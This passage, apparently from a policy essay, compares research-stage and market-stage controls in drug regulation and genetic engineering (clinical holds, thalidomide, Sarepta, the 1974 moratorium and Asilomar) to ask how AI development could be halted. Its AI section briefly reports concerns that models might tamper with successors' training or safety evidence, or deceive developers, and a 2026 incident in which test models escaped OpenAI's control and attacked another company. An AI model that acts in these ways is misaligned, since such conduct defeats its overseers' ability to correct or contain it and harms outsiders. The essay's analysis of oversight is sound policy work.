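# Controls on research and controls on sale in biosafety, drug and nuclear regulation, and what they show about halting AI development

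## Two stages at which a dangerous technology can be controlled

Governments control dangerous technologies at two broad stages. A market-stage control restricts sale, release or public use and leaves earlier work largely unrestricted. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, but its chemists can invent the compound and test it in a dish without the agency's approval. A research-stage control restricts experiments, possession of materials, construction or development, whether or not anyone ever sells anything. An American university must register with the federal government before it can keep Ebola virus.

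Most regulated fields combine controls on research with controls on sale. Drug law, for example, also covers research, since a company must file with the FDA before it gives an unapproved drug to people in a trial.

| Stage | A control that applies there | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone conceives them | Research-stage |
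| Experiment | Conditions that a funding agency sets on gene-splicing in the laboratories it pays for | Research-stage |
| Possession of material | Registration of laboratories that hold listed pathogens | Research-stage |
| Construction | A permit to build a nuclear reactor | Research-stage |
| Trial on people | The filing that must precede a drug trial | Research-stage |
| Sale | Approval of a new drug | Market-stage |
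| Use after sale | Recalls, and a duty to report side effects | Market-stage |

Few technologies pass through all seven. The placement of approval points matters more. An approval point is a moment at which work may not continue without permission. A halt is an order or promise to stop an activity for a set time or until a condition is met. A regulator who already has an approval point can impose a halt by withholding permission, but without one, the regulator must issue a new order, find the people doing the work and make them stop.

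### Means of enforcement

A control's effectiveness depends largely on what its regulator can withhold or impose. Six means of enforcement recur across biology, medicine and nuclear power, and they apply to quite different people.

Conditions on funding bind only those who take the money. A government that pays for most of the research in a field can use these conditions to stop much of it at once, without a new statute, but privately funded laboratories can carry on. A licensing requirement binds anyone in the country who carries out the licensed activity, whether public or private, and the regulator can suspend a licence. However, someone must detect unlicensed operators before the requirement can be enforced against them.

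Custody of materials restricts anyone who cannot get the material elsewhere, including people who would ignore the law. Enriched uranium is the standard example. Custody becomes less effective once people can make the material themselves, as has begun to happen with viruses that a laboratory can assemble from ordered DNA.

Controls on sale apply to anyone who wants to sell in the territory, which gives the government of a large market leverage over foreign firms that its police could never reach. They also discourage research indirectly, since investors are reluctant to pay for work on a product that nobody will be allowed to sell. But they do not constrain a developer who does not need to sell.

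Criminal law binds everyone in a jurisdiction, including private individuals, but authorities usually enforce it only after an offence, which a prosecutor has to detect and prove. Treaty inspection binds only the states that have joined the treaty and, through their domestic law, the companies and institutes inside them.

### Harm that comes before the sale

Controls on sale are enough only if a technology has to be released to cause harm. This is roughly true of most drugs. A toxic compound harms nobody while it is sealed in a flask, and the people at risk before approval are the trial volunteers, who are covered by a separate rule in drug law.

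Rules about sales, however strict, cannot prevent accidents at laboratories and reactors that have nothing on the market. In 1978, for example, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox, the year after the world's last natural case. A laboratory in the same building was studying the virus. In January 1961, a small experimental reactor that the US Army ran in Idaho killed its three operators during maintenance.

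Earlier control is not always better. Research-stage controls apply to work whose results nobody yet knows, so they catch many harmless projects along with the few dangerous ones. They also demand more of regulators, because an experimenter can work out of sight, while a seller has to come forward with a finished product that others can test. If a technology can do harm only after its release, a market-stage control is cheaper and easier to enforce, and there is little reason to intervene earlier. The right stage therefore depends on how much damage each technology can do while it is still in its makers' hands.

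### The question for AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Many runs now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computation strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that a thief can copy like any other file. Compute refers both to the hardware a developer uses to train or run a model and to the number of operations performed. The hardware is the input to AI most like a controlled material, because the chips have to be manufactured, shipped and powered. Internal deployment is the use of a model within the company that built it, including to build the next model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by stage, from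 research to internal deployment to external deployment.

Since 2023 the larger AI companies have published safety frameworks, documents that name dangerous levels of capability and say what the company will do if a model reaches them. Many of the dangers they list are forms of misuse, such as using a model to make a biological weapon. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines misuse as the use of deployed or stolen models by people who mean harm. Outsiders need access to a model to misuse it, so companies usually restrict release until safeguards are in place. Google requires its safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, not for internal use or further development. Restricting release does not prevent theft, which Google addresses separately by securing the model's weights.

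The other kind of danger is loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This can happen even if the model has no customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places the near-term risk mainly inside the major AI companies, where a heavily used model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Frameworks therefore tend to address this risk earlier, by restricting internal use or halting development. For a model with "High" ability in cyberattack, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and for safeguards against a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) before large-scale internal deployment.

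Company policies usually pair misuse with limits on release and loss of control with limits on development, but there are exceptions. OpenAI promises to halt further development at its higher "Critical" level for biological and cyber capabilities too, although their dangers are mostly from misuse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve company policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. It explains the development halts by the risk of theft and by the concern that some failures, such as a model deceiving its developers, may be possible to detect and fix only during training. The policy of G42, an Emirati company, covers only biological and cyber threats but still promises to pause development if the company cannot secure the model's weights well enough.

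METR's count is also out of date. It includes Anthropic, whose first policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the 2026 version, Anthropic no longer makes that commitment unilaterally, reasoning that a lone pause might let the least careful developers set the pace.

For some years, people argued about whether AI could do harm before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discussed licences for development and for deployment, and argued that deployment licences alone would probably not be adequate for models capable of large-scale harm. Someone might steal or leak a model before it is deployed. Developers also use models internally and give them to paid testers well before wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. METR made a similar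 case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), and concluded that laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and should avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the system involved as an unreleased model under internal cyber testing. One incident is poor evidence of how often this will happen, but it shows that an AI model can harm outsiders before anyone has released it.

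OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By then the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If someone other than the developer had to accept that documentation, the requirement would be an approval point in the middle of research, closer to a reactor permit than to the approval of a drug.

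Drug approval nevertheless remains a popular model for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends approval regulation partly because developers build frontier models in a fairly standard series of steps, which suits regulatory checkpoints, and partly because developers know much more about their models than anyone else does. Both reasons apply as readily to a training run as to a release. The paper also cites the risks of widespread deployment, which support a checkpoint only at release. The comparison with drugs therefore doesn't settle which stage to regulate, and it matters a good deal whether a regulator copies the FDA's power over sales or its power over trials.

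### Five questions for each precedent

If some of the harm can come before release, a halt meant to prevent it must cover training and internal use. Six precedents help show whether anyone could enforce such a halt: drug approval, the early restrictions on genetic engineering, gain-of-function policy (covering experiments that make pathogens more dangerous), permits to hold pathogens, reactor licensing, and the treaties against weapons development. They differ widely in age and subject, so comparing them is useful only if the same questions are asked about each.

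1. What triggers the control? The trigger may be an act, such as a sale or the start of construction, or it may be an item on a list. Inspectors can check either without much argument. A judgement about danger is harder to pin down, and the AI frameworks rest on judgements of that kind. When OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that its unreleased model Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold, the finding was that the company could not rule it out.

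2. Whom does it bind? The answer follows largely from the means of enforcement. It decides where the work can go when one group of people has to stop, whether to a private sponsor, to another country or to a company that made no promise.

3. What can the regulator observe? Anyone can see a drug on a pharmacy shelf. A training run takes place inside a data centre, and from outside it is hard to tell from other heavy use of computers. In the case of Astra, the company ran the evaluations, interpreted them and then chose to publish the result.

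4. What does it exempt? A halt with wide exemptions may stop very little, and one with none may stop the safety work along with everything else. OpenAI's measures in August 2026 illustrate the difficulty. The company paused those activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, let compliant ones proceed, and moved safety and alignment work to the front of the queue for secure facilities.

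5. How did past halts end? Some halts end because researchers have met the condition that justified them, and others because a deadline passed, a government changed or the people bound by them lost patience. The distinction matters a great deal for AI, where a developer under a halt would be watching its competitors, and where a promise to stop "until" safeguards exist leaves someone to decide when they do.

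## Drug approval and the power to stop human trials

American drug law is best known for controlling sales, but the FDA can also stop a human trial, by telephone if necessary. This power grew out of the control on sales. It begins only when someone is about to take the drug, and it works largely because the company running the trial hopes to sell a product later.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

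Researchers can also test drugs on animals without the FDA's permission. The federal trial rules, in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, exempt drugs meant only for test-tube or animal work, provided the maker ships them under the conditions for research supplies. The agency still influences this work because it will judge the results later. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists animal data too limited to support the planned dose among the reasons for stopping a trial.

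Before anyone takes the drug, the person or organisation responsible for the trial, called the sponsor, must file an investigational new drug application (IND). It describes the drug's chemistry and manufacture, the animal results, the planned trial and the doctors who will run it. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial may start without explicit approval.

Human trials usually run in three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand and gathers the evidence for weighing benefit against risk. One IND can cover more than one phase, so the sponsor does not have to wait another 30 days before each one. The sponsor must tell the FDA within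 15 days about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and within seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

A sponsor with good results then files a marketing application, which the FDA must explicitly approve before the drug can be sold. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects. If the FDA approved the drug early on preliminary evidence, the company must also complete a trial to confirm the benefit.

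### An exemption from a ban on shipping

The FDA's power over trials comes from a ban on distributing unapproved new drugs, not from a separate licence for research. Section 355 of title 21 of the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New drugs*, forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The list of prohibited acts on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, includes shipping a drug in breach of that section, and offenders can go to prison.

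On its own, the ban would prevent any new drug from being approved, because a company needs trial data to win approval and could not lawfully send the drug to the hospitals that would produce the data. While an IND is in effect, the drug is exempt from the approval requirement and the sponsor may ship it for clinical investigation. The regulations still give "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug" as another name for the filing. A sponsor that ships a drug without an IND is in the same legal position as a company selling an unapproved medicine.

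Within the United States, the rules apply to companies, universities, government agencies and individual doctors, whoever pays for the work. They usually cover locally made drugs too, because the law presumes a connection with interstate commerce. The rules also have a simple trigger, which is giving the drug to even one human subject.

The exemptions mostly concern drugs already on the market. A doctor may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose without an IND. A researcher may also run a trial of an approved drug without one, if the trial does not significantly raise the risk to patients and is not meant to support a new claim for the drug.

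### Thalidomide

The 1938 drug law required a company to satisfy the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it. Until 1963, however, an exemption for research let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for investigation without first showing the agency their evidence or plans. Richardson-Merrell, an American firm, used this exemption to distribute thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, on a large scale.

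The firm's marketing application arrived in September 1960 and went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey recalled in an oral history for the FDA that a drug was then approved automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey and two colleagues objected repeatedly. Many of the doctors' reports in the application read more like testimonials than studies. Early in 1961 Kelsey saw a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in long-term users, which led the reviewers to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company had studied it only in late pregnancy. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and Richardson-Merrell formally withdrew its American application the following March.

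Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The control on sale worked in the United States, where the drug was never approved as a sedative, but American patients received it anyway. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 people, at least 207 of them pregnant.

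The FDA did not know this during its review. When Kelsey asked who was testing the drug, the company supplied a list of 30 or 40 investigators. The company had run the testing more like a sales campaign than a trial, and its representatives had told many of the other doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records.

The same ignorance made it hard to stop the supply. In December 1961 the company warned only a limited group of doctors. The FDA asked for the full list in April 1962, and its inspectors then had to visit more than 1,000 doctors to collect leftover tablets and ask about pregnant patients. The agency did not hear that the company had completed its recall until 20 July, nearly eight months after learning of the German withdrawal.

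FDA staff identified about 17 affected births in the United States. Tantibanchachai attributes all of them to women in the trials, but Kelsey, in her account to the FDA, traced ten to the trial supply and seven or more to thalidomide obtained overseas. The true number was probably higher. Kelsey acknowledged that records were poor and that nobody knew how many pregnancies had ended in miscarriage or stillbirth. A HuffPost series puts the number of doctors at 1,267. It also argues that faulty data led to undercounts of both the affected infants and the pregnant women in the trials.

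The news revived a stalled drug bill, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. The amendments required proof that a drug was both safe and effective before it could be sold, and they ended approval by default. The amendments and the FDA's 1963 rules also required the sponsor of a trial to submit its evidence before the first human dose, name its investigators and report alarming side effects immediately. Senator Jacob Javits added a requirement that patients consent, because many women who took thalidomide had not known it was experimental.

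The current rules also prohibit the commercial approach that Richardson-Merrell took. A sponsor may not test-market an investigational drug or promote it as safe or effective. The sponsor may charge for the drug only with the FDA's written authorisation, and generally only enough to recover its direct costs.

Enforcement took longer. Kelsey, who became head of the FDA branch that reviewed INDs, recalled that companies later distributed another drug, dimethyl sulfoxide, in much the same way, and that the agency again learned afterwards who had received it. Inspectors who checked investigators' records found serious discrepancies and some falsified data. The FDA began to bar investigators with such records from receiving experimental drugs, and in 1967 it set up a unit to check on investigators. The filing requirement had given the agency a list of trials, but it still needed staff to check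 that the list was accurate.

The reform may have done considerable harm. According to Tantibanchachai, the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drug entities a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after, and critics accused the law of suppressing useful medicines. The fall is weak evidence against the controls on trials in particular, because the law also began requiring proof of effectiveness, and some of the drugs it kept off the market would not have worked.

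### How a clinical hold works

A clinical hold is an order by the FDA to delay or suspend a trial. If the trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is under way, the sponsor may not enrol anyone new, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them.

The main grounds concern the people in the trial. In Phase 1, the FDA may impose a hold if it finds:

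- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to them
- investigators who lack the training to run the trial
- misleading or seriously incomplete information in the document that briefs the investigators
- too little information to assess the risks
- the exclusion of men or women who could have children from a trial for a life-threatening disease, because of possible harm to fertility or a fetus

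In later phases it may also act against a trial whose design is clearly unable to meet its aims.

The FDA normally tries to settle a problem with the sponsor before putting a trial on hold, unless patients face immediate and serious danger. Its advice is not binding unless it comes with a hold order. An official can impose a hold by telephone and then has up to 30 days to explain the reasons in writing.

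To get the hold lifted, the sponsor must answer every deficiency that the FDA has identified. The agency then has 30 days to reply, but if it misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped until the FDA says it may resume. This reverses the rule for a first trial, which the sponsor may begin if the FDA doesn't respond. The rule for holds protects patients when a reviewer is too overworked to reply in time, but it prolongs the sponsor's delay. The sponsor can ask for reconsideration, but asking does not restart the trial.

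A hold stops the human trial but not the laboratory work that might make it safer. The sponsor may keep making the compound, testing it in animals and improving the manufacturing process, and often must do so to answer the FDA's objections.

The FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 initial INDs in fiscal year 2013 and placed 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold in the first 30 days. Reviewers most often cited problems with the drug's chemistry or manufacture, ahead of the trial's design and the animal toxicology. More than half of the applications placed on hold became active within a year. Commercial and academic sponsors fared about equally. These figures cover only initial reviews in one year, not holds on trials already in progress.

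A broader count in Bioprocess Online (2023), based on the FDA's own numbers, gives an average of 664 holds a year between 2017 and 2021, up from 557 between 2001 and 2016. This counts hold orders, so the increase may partly reflect a larger number of trials. Both sets of figures show that the FDA stops trials routinely. It usually does so for a specific fault that the sponsor can correct, which is very different from halting a whole field until somebody decides it is safe.

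### Sarepta in July 2025

On the same day in July 2025, the FDA tried to stop Sarepta Therapeutics' trials and its sales, but the two actions had different legal force. Sarepta sold Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. It was also testing gene therapies for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy that used the same type of virus to carry a gene into the body.

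Three patients had died of acute liver failure. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) reports that two were children with Duchenne who could no longer walk and the third was an adult in a limb-girdle trial. The first two deaths became public in March and June. The press reported the third, that of a 51-year-old man, on 17 July, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*, and Sarepta did not tell investors until the next day.

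On 18 July the FDA announced that it had placed the limb-girdle trials on clinical hold. It had also asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys voluntarily, and the company had refused. In a statement quoted by Global Genes, Sarepta said that its data showed no new safety signal in patients who could still walk, and that it would keep supplying them.

Three days later Sarepta gave way and announced a voluntary and temporary pause in all US shipments from the end of 22 July, in a letter published by PPMD (2025), an organisation for families affected by Duchenne. The pause lasted about a week for patients who could walk. CHKD's *FDA Lifts Hold on ELEVIDYS for Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2025), a notice from a children's hospital, reported on 29 July that the FDA had told Sarepta it could resume those deliveries. The pause was never a hold in the legal sense, although the hospital's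 headline called it one.

| | Limb-girdle trials | Sales of Elevidys |
|---|---|---|
| FDA action on 18 July | Clinical hold | Request to stop shipping |
| Could Sarepta lawfully continue? | No | Yes |
| Sarepta's response | Had already paused most of the programmes | Refused, then paused after 22 July |
| Whose decision was it to resume? | The FDA's | Sarepta's, though it waited for the FDA |

The FDA did have stronger powers over the approved product. It can suspend the licence of a biological product such as a gene therapy if it finds grounds for revoking the licence and a danger to health, and it can order a recall if a batch presents an imminent or substantial hazard. But the company already has permission to sell and can contest those findings. To stop a trial, the FDA only has to find that the volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk. After approval, much of the burden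 of proof moves from the company to the regulator.

Although the hold was legally binding, it probably had less practical effect than the request. Two days before the hold, Sarepta had announced a restructuring that paused all but one of its limb-girdle programmes, and it had already finished dosing patients in the remaining one. The request interrupted the supply of a product that the company was selling.

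Sarepta had good reason to give in. It needed the FDA's agreement to new safety labelling, and the approval of Elevidys for patients who could not walk depended on a further trial to confirm the benefit. On the day of the request, the agency also revoked a designation, granted the previous month, that could have eased the review of later products using the same virus. Publicity and pressure from doctors may have mattered too, so it is unclear how much effect the FDA's request had on its own. In November 2025 the agency approved a new label with a prominent warning about liver failure, and limited Elevidys to patients who can walk.

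### Why sponsors comply

A company that ignored a clinical hold would be shipping an unapproved drug without an exemption, which is a crime. The FDA could terminate the IND and require the company to recall or dispose of its remaining stock. But someone has to notice the violation before it can be prosecuted, and fear of prosecution is probably not the main reason sponsors obey holds.

The commercial reason is stronger. Trials are expensive, and their results are worth money chiefly because they can persuade the FDA to approve the drug. A sponsor that continued a trial despite a hold would be paying for evidence that the agency had good reason to reject. It also could not easily keep the trial secret and profit from it later, because it would have to submit the patients' records with its application for approval, which would expose the offence.

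A trial needs doctors and hospitals, and they also have reasons to refuse to take part in an unauthorized one. The doctors sign commitments to follow the rules and can lose access to experimental drugs if they break them. Hospital committees must approve the trial separately. A sponsor would have to persuade all of them to take a legal risk for a drug that might never reach the market.

Compliance is less reliable when sponsors do not expect to sell the product. Kelsey estimated for the FDA that, by the mid-1970s, perhaps a third of INDs concerned drugs with commercial potential, and that many of the rest came from individual doctors studying how the body works or trying a marketed drug for a new use. The FDA can still stop these sponsors, but because they have little to gain from a later approval, it relies more on the criminal law, their employers and the companies that supply the drug.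 An "FDA for AI" would have the same weakness with models that developers keep for internal use.

### Trials abroad and the notification proposal

An IND governs trials in the United States. A company that first tests a new drug on volunteers in Melbourne follows Australian rules and does not need an IND. It may still use the results in an American application if the trial met the FDA's standards and the agency can verify the data. This is lawful, but it means the FDA may have no power to stop the first human doses of a drug that it will later be asked to approve.

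Companies were running trials abroad well before the present dispute. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) cites a government finding from 2010 that more than half of all trial sites were outside the United States, and that 80% of marketing applications contained data from foreign studies. These companies still need data the FDA will accept before they can sell a drug in the United States, but the FDA's power to impose a hold does not extend to their trials abroad.

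US officials now regard the movement of early trials abroad as a competitive threat. China overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). In April 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said that China had been starting four times as many as the United States. He also said that the average time from a company's first request for advice to permission to begin a trial was about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan from the FDA's parent department, HHS, puts the time from a final protocol to the start of a trial in Australia at fewer than 70 days.

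In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the FDA asked Congress to create a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway" as an optional alternative to the ordinary IND for some Phase 1 trials. It argued that American requirements had contributed to the growth of early research in China and Australia, and that small biotechnology firms suffered most. The proposal would amend section 355, so the agency cannot adopt it in full without legislation.

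The word "notification" suggests the Australian system, in which an ethics committee reviews the trial and the sponsor notifies the national regulator. American law is already close to this, because a trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days. Those 30 days are only about 8% of the 380 days in Makary's comparison. Most of the delay comes from preparing the evidence, which a faster reply from the FDA would barely affect. The proposal therefore goes beyond changing the deadline. As BioCentury's *FDA proposing pathway to cut time to first-in-human trials* (2026) explains, it would let sponsors replace some animal tests with validated methods that do not use animals, whereas other countries have mainly sped up the review.

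The evidence that regulation drove the trials away is suggestive at best. China's totals include trials by its own growing drug industry, which would probably run many of its first trials at home whatever the FDA required. The American figures from 2010 also predate the 2015 Chinese reforms that officials now cite. Waiting times do differ, and a small firm spending its investors' money every month has an obvious reason to care, but a count of Chinese trials does not show how many trials the United States lost.

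It is even harder to tell how much the extra caution protects volunteers. IFP, an American policy institute, argues that Australian trials start sooner and cost less while preserving safety. If so, the United States could relax its rules with little added risk to volunteers. But serious harm in Phase 1 is rare, so a good record in a country with a modest number of trials cannot rule out a small increase in risk. The FDA also has its own interest in reform. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (2026) lists the agency's loss of influence over trials that go abroad among the reasons for change. A somewhat weaker rule may protect more people than a strict one if the strict one leads companies to run their trials elsewhere.

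Arnold & Porter describes calls by some members of Congress for a law that would bar the FDA from considering certain clinical data from China in support of an IND. Such a law would extend American control to trials that the FDA cannot stop, because their results would be less useful for entering the American market. It could also force researchers to repeat a trial on new volunteers when sound evidence already existed.

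The FDA launched a pilot version of the faster route on 15 September 2026, before Congress had settled the matter (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Research institutions will help companies prepare their applications and advise on whether the evidence is adequate, and companies will be able to submit material in stages. The FDA set a deadline of 30 October for requests to join. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported that the agency planned to choose the outside reviewers by the end of the year and to receive the first applications in 2027.

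Under the June design that Cooley described, the institutions' recommendations are only advisory, and the FDA can still inspect trials, disqualify investigators and impose clinical holds. In response to competition from abroad, the agency has so far been more willing to make trials easier to start than to give up its power to stop them.

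## Genetic engineering: a halt on experiments in 1974 and a halt on approvals in 1998

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a small group of American scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments, though they had no legal power to enforce the request. In 1998 European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops, while European laboratories went on modifying plants and bacteria. Drug law controls both research and sale, but the 1974 halt applied only to research and the 1998 halt only to sale.

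### The 1974 letter

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that carries tumour genes, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, telephoned Berg to argue against the plan. He feared that the hybrid DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists use constantly and that lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule this out and dropped the experiment.

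By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, to put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg. His committee published its answer in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974.

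In that letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

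The 1974 letter asked researchers only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and the rest of the field could continue. It was much narrower than the moratorium on all recombinant DNA research that people often remember.

The committee admitted that it was acting on possible risks, with few experimental data. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Under so vague a condition it could have lasted for years, but the committee's letter also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which set a rough date for deciding whether to go on. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

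### Why scientists kept to it

Cook-Deegan knows of no violation, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as universally observed. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a secret breach is possible. But a scientist would have found it hard to benefit from one, because scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them, and publication would have revealed the breach to the people who had agreed to wait.

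The field was also small. Berg and colleagues wrote of "several groups" planning such work, and every gene-splicing experiment they cited had at least one of the letter's eleven signatories among its authors. Most of the people best placed to break the halt had therefore helped write the letter calling for it. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so anyone who ignored the letter would soon be applying to the agency for funding.

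Cook-Deegan gives more weight to the scientists' motives. At first they were worried about the hazard, and later they understood that a breach could lose them public trust and endanger the research. All of these reasons probably mattered, and the short wait made them easier to act on. A laboratory lost little by waiting seven months if its rivals were waiting too.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

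The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg's committee invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and 16 reporters. The reporters agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under containment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched four levels of precaution to the estimated risk. The precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench to working behind air locks and showering before leaving. The participants also proposed biological barriers, which would still work after a spill. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, carrying plasmids that could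 not spread to other hosts.

Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product. But for most of the deferred work, the halt ended after just over seven months.

The halt on experiments ended without much new knowledge about the danger. The statement conceded that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The participants had instead met the other half of the letter's condition by agreeing on ways to prevent the molecules from spreading.

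NIH's new advisory committee met as soon as the conference closed and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, for work as hazardous as handling the most dangerous known pathogens. They also graded the bacteria by how well they could survive outside the laboratory. At the middle grade, EK2, no more than about one in 100 million should survive.

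The scientists' request had become a condition of funding. Researchers now had to identify which of a set of categories their experiment fell into, and a committee at their institution oversaw the work. The guidelines did not bind privately funded laboratories, but Cook-Deegan reports that those laboratories generally followed them too.

### The breach in San Francisco

The first known violation came within a year. The guidelines required the NIH director to certify a plasmid before anyone used it with mammalian DNA. In January 1977 the advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322, a convenient new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, but wanted more data before certification. After the news reached UCSF by telephone, Axel Ullrich, a researcher there, started using the uncertified plasmid to clone the rat gene for insulin (copy it inside bacteria). Several groups were racing to do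 this first.

Cook-Deegan judges that the breach was inadvertent, because Ullrich had not understood the difference between approval and certification. That explains only the start of the work, since by Cook-Deegan's own account Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, almost a month before confirming that the cloning had succeeded. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after the head of the laboratory discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. The group repeated the work with another plasmid after NIH certified it in April, and announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt.

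The public learned of it on 30 September, from a reporter at *Science*. Other scientists had grounds for suspicion by then. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that people in the field were asking how the San Francisco group had finished so quickly under the rules, when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action. In a later patent case over the same gene, a federal judge cast doubt on their findings.

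The episode also showed a weakness in certifying tools one at a time. Tests later showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, and NIH certified it in July. While waiting for certification, the researchers had to switch to a plasmid that worked less well and was probably less safe.

NIH suspended Charles Thomas's recombinant DNA grants for five months because a formal agreement was missing from its files. Thomas, a Harvard biologist, openly considered the dangers imaginary, but the investigators eventually found that his laboratory had followed the guidelines all along. He still fared worse than another scientist who had actually violated them.

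The other known breach was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without approval from his university's ethics committee. He had told both patients that the treatment would not involve recombinant DNA. NIH ended several of his grants and required his later applications to include NIH's report on the case. He also resigned as head of his department. Unlike a clinical hold, a funding condition can constrain a scientist's work abroad, as long as the scientist still wants the funder's money.

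### Cambridge turns the guidelines into law

The funding condition did not cover private laboratories. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the first to regulate them. After months of hearings and a temporary local moratorium, its city council voted 9–0 on 7 February 1977 for an ordinance. The ordinance became law, although the National Library of Medicine's history claims that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s did.

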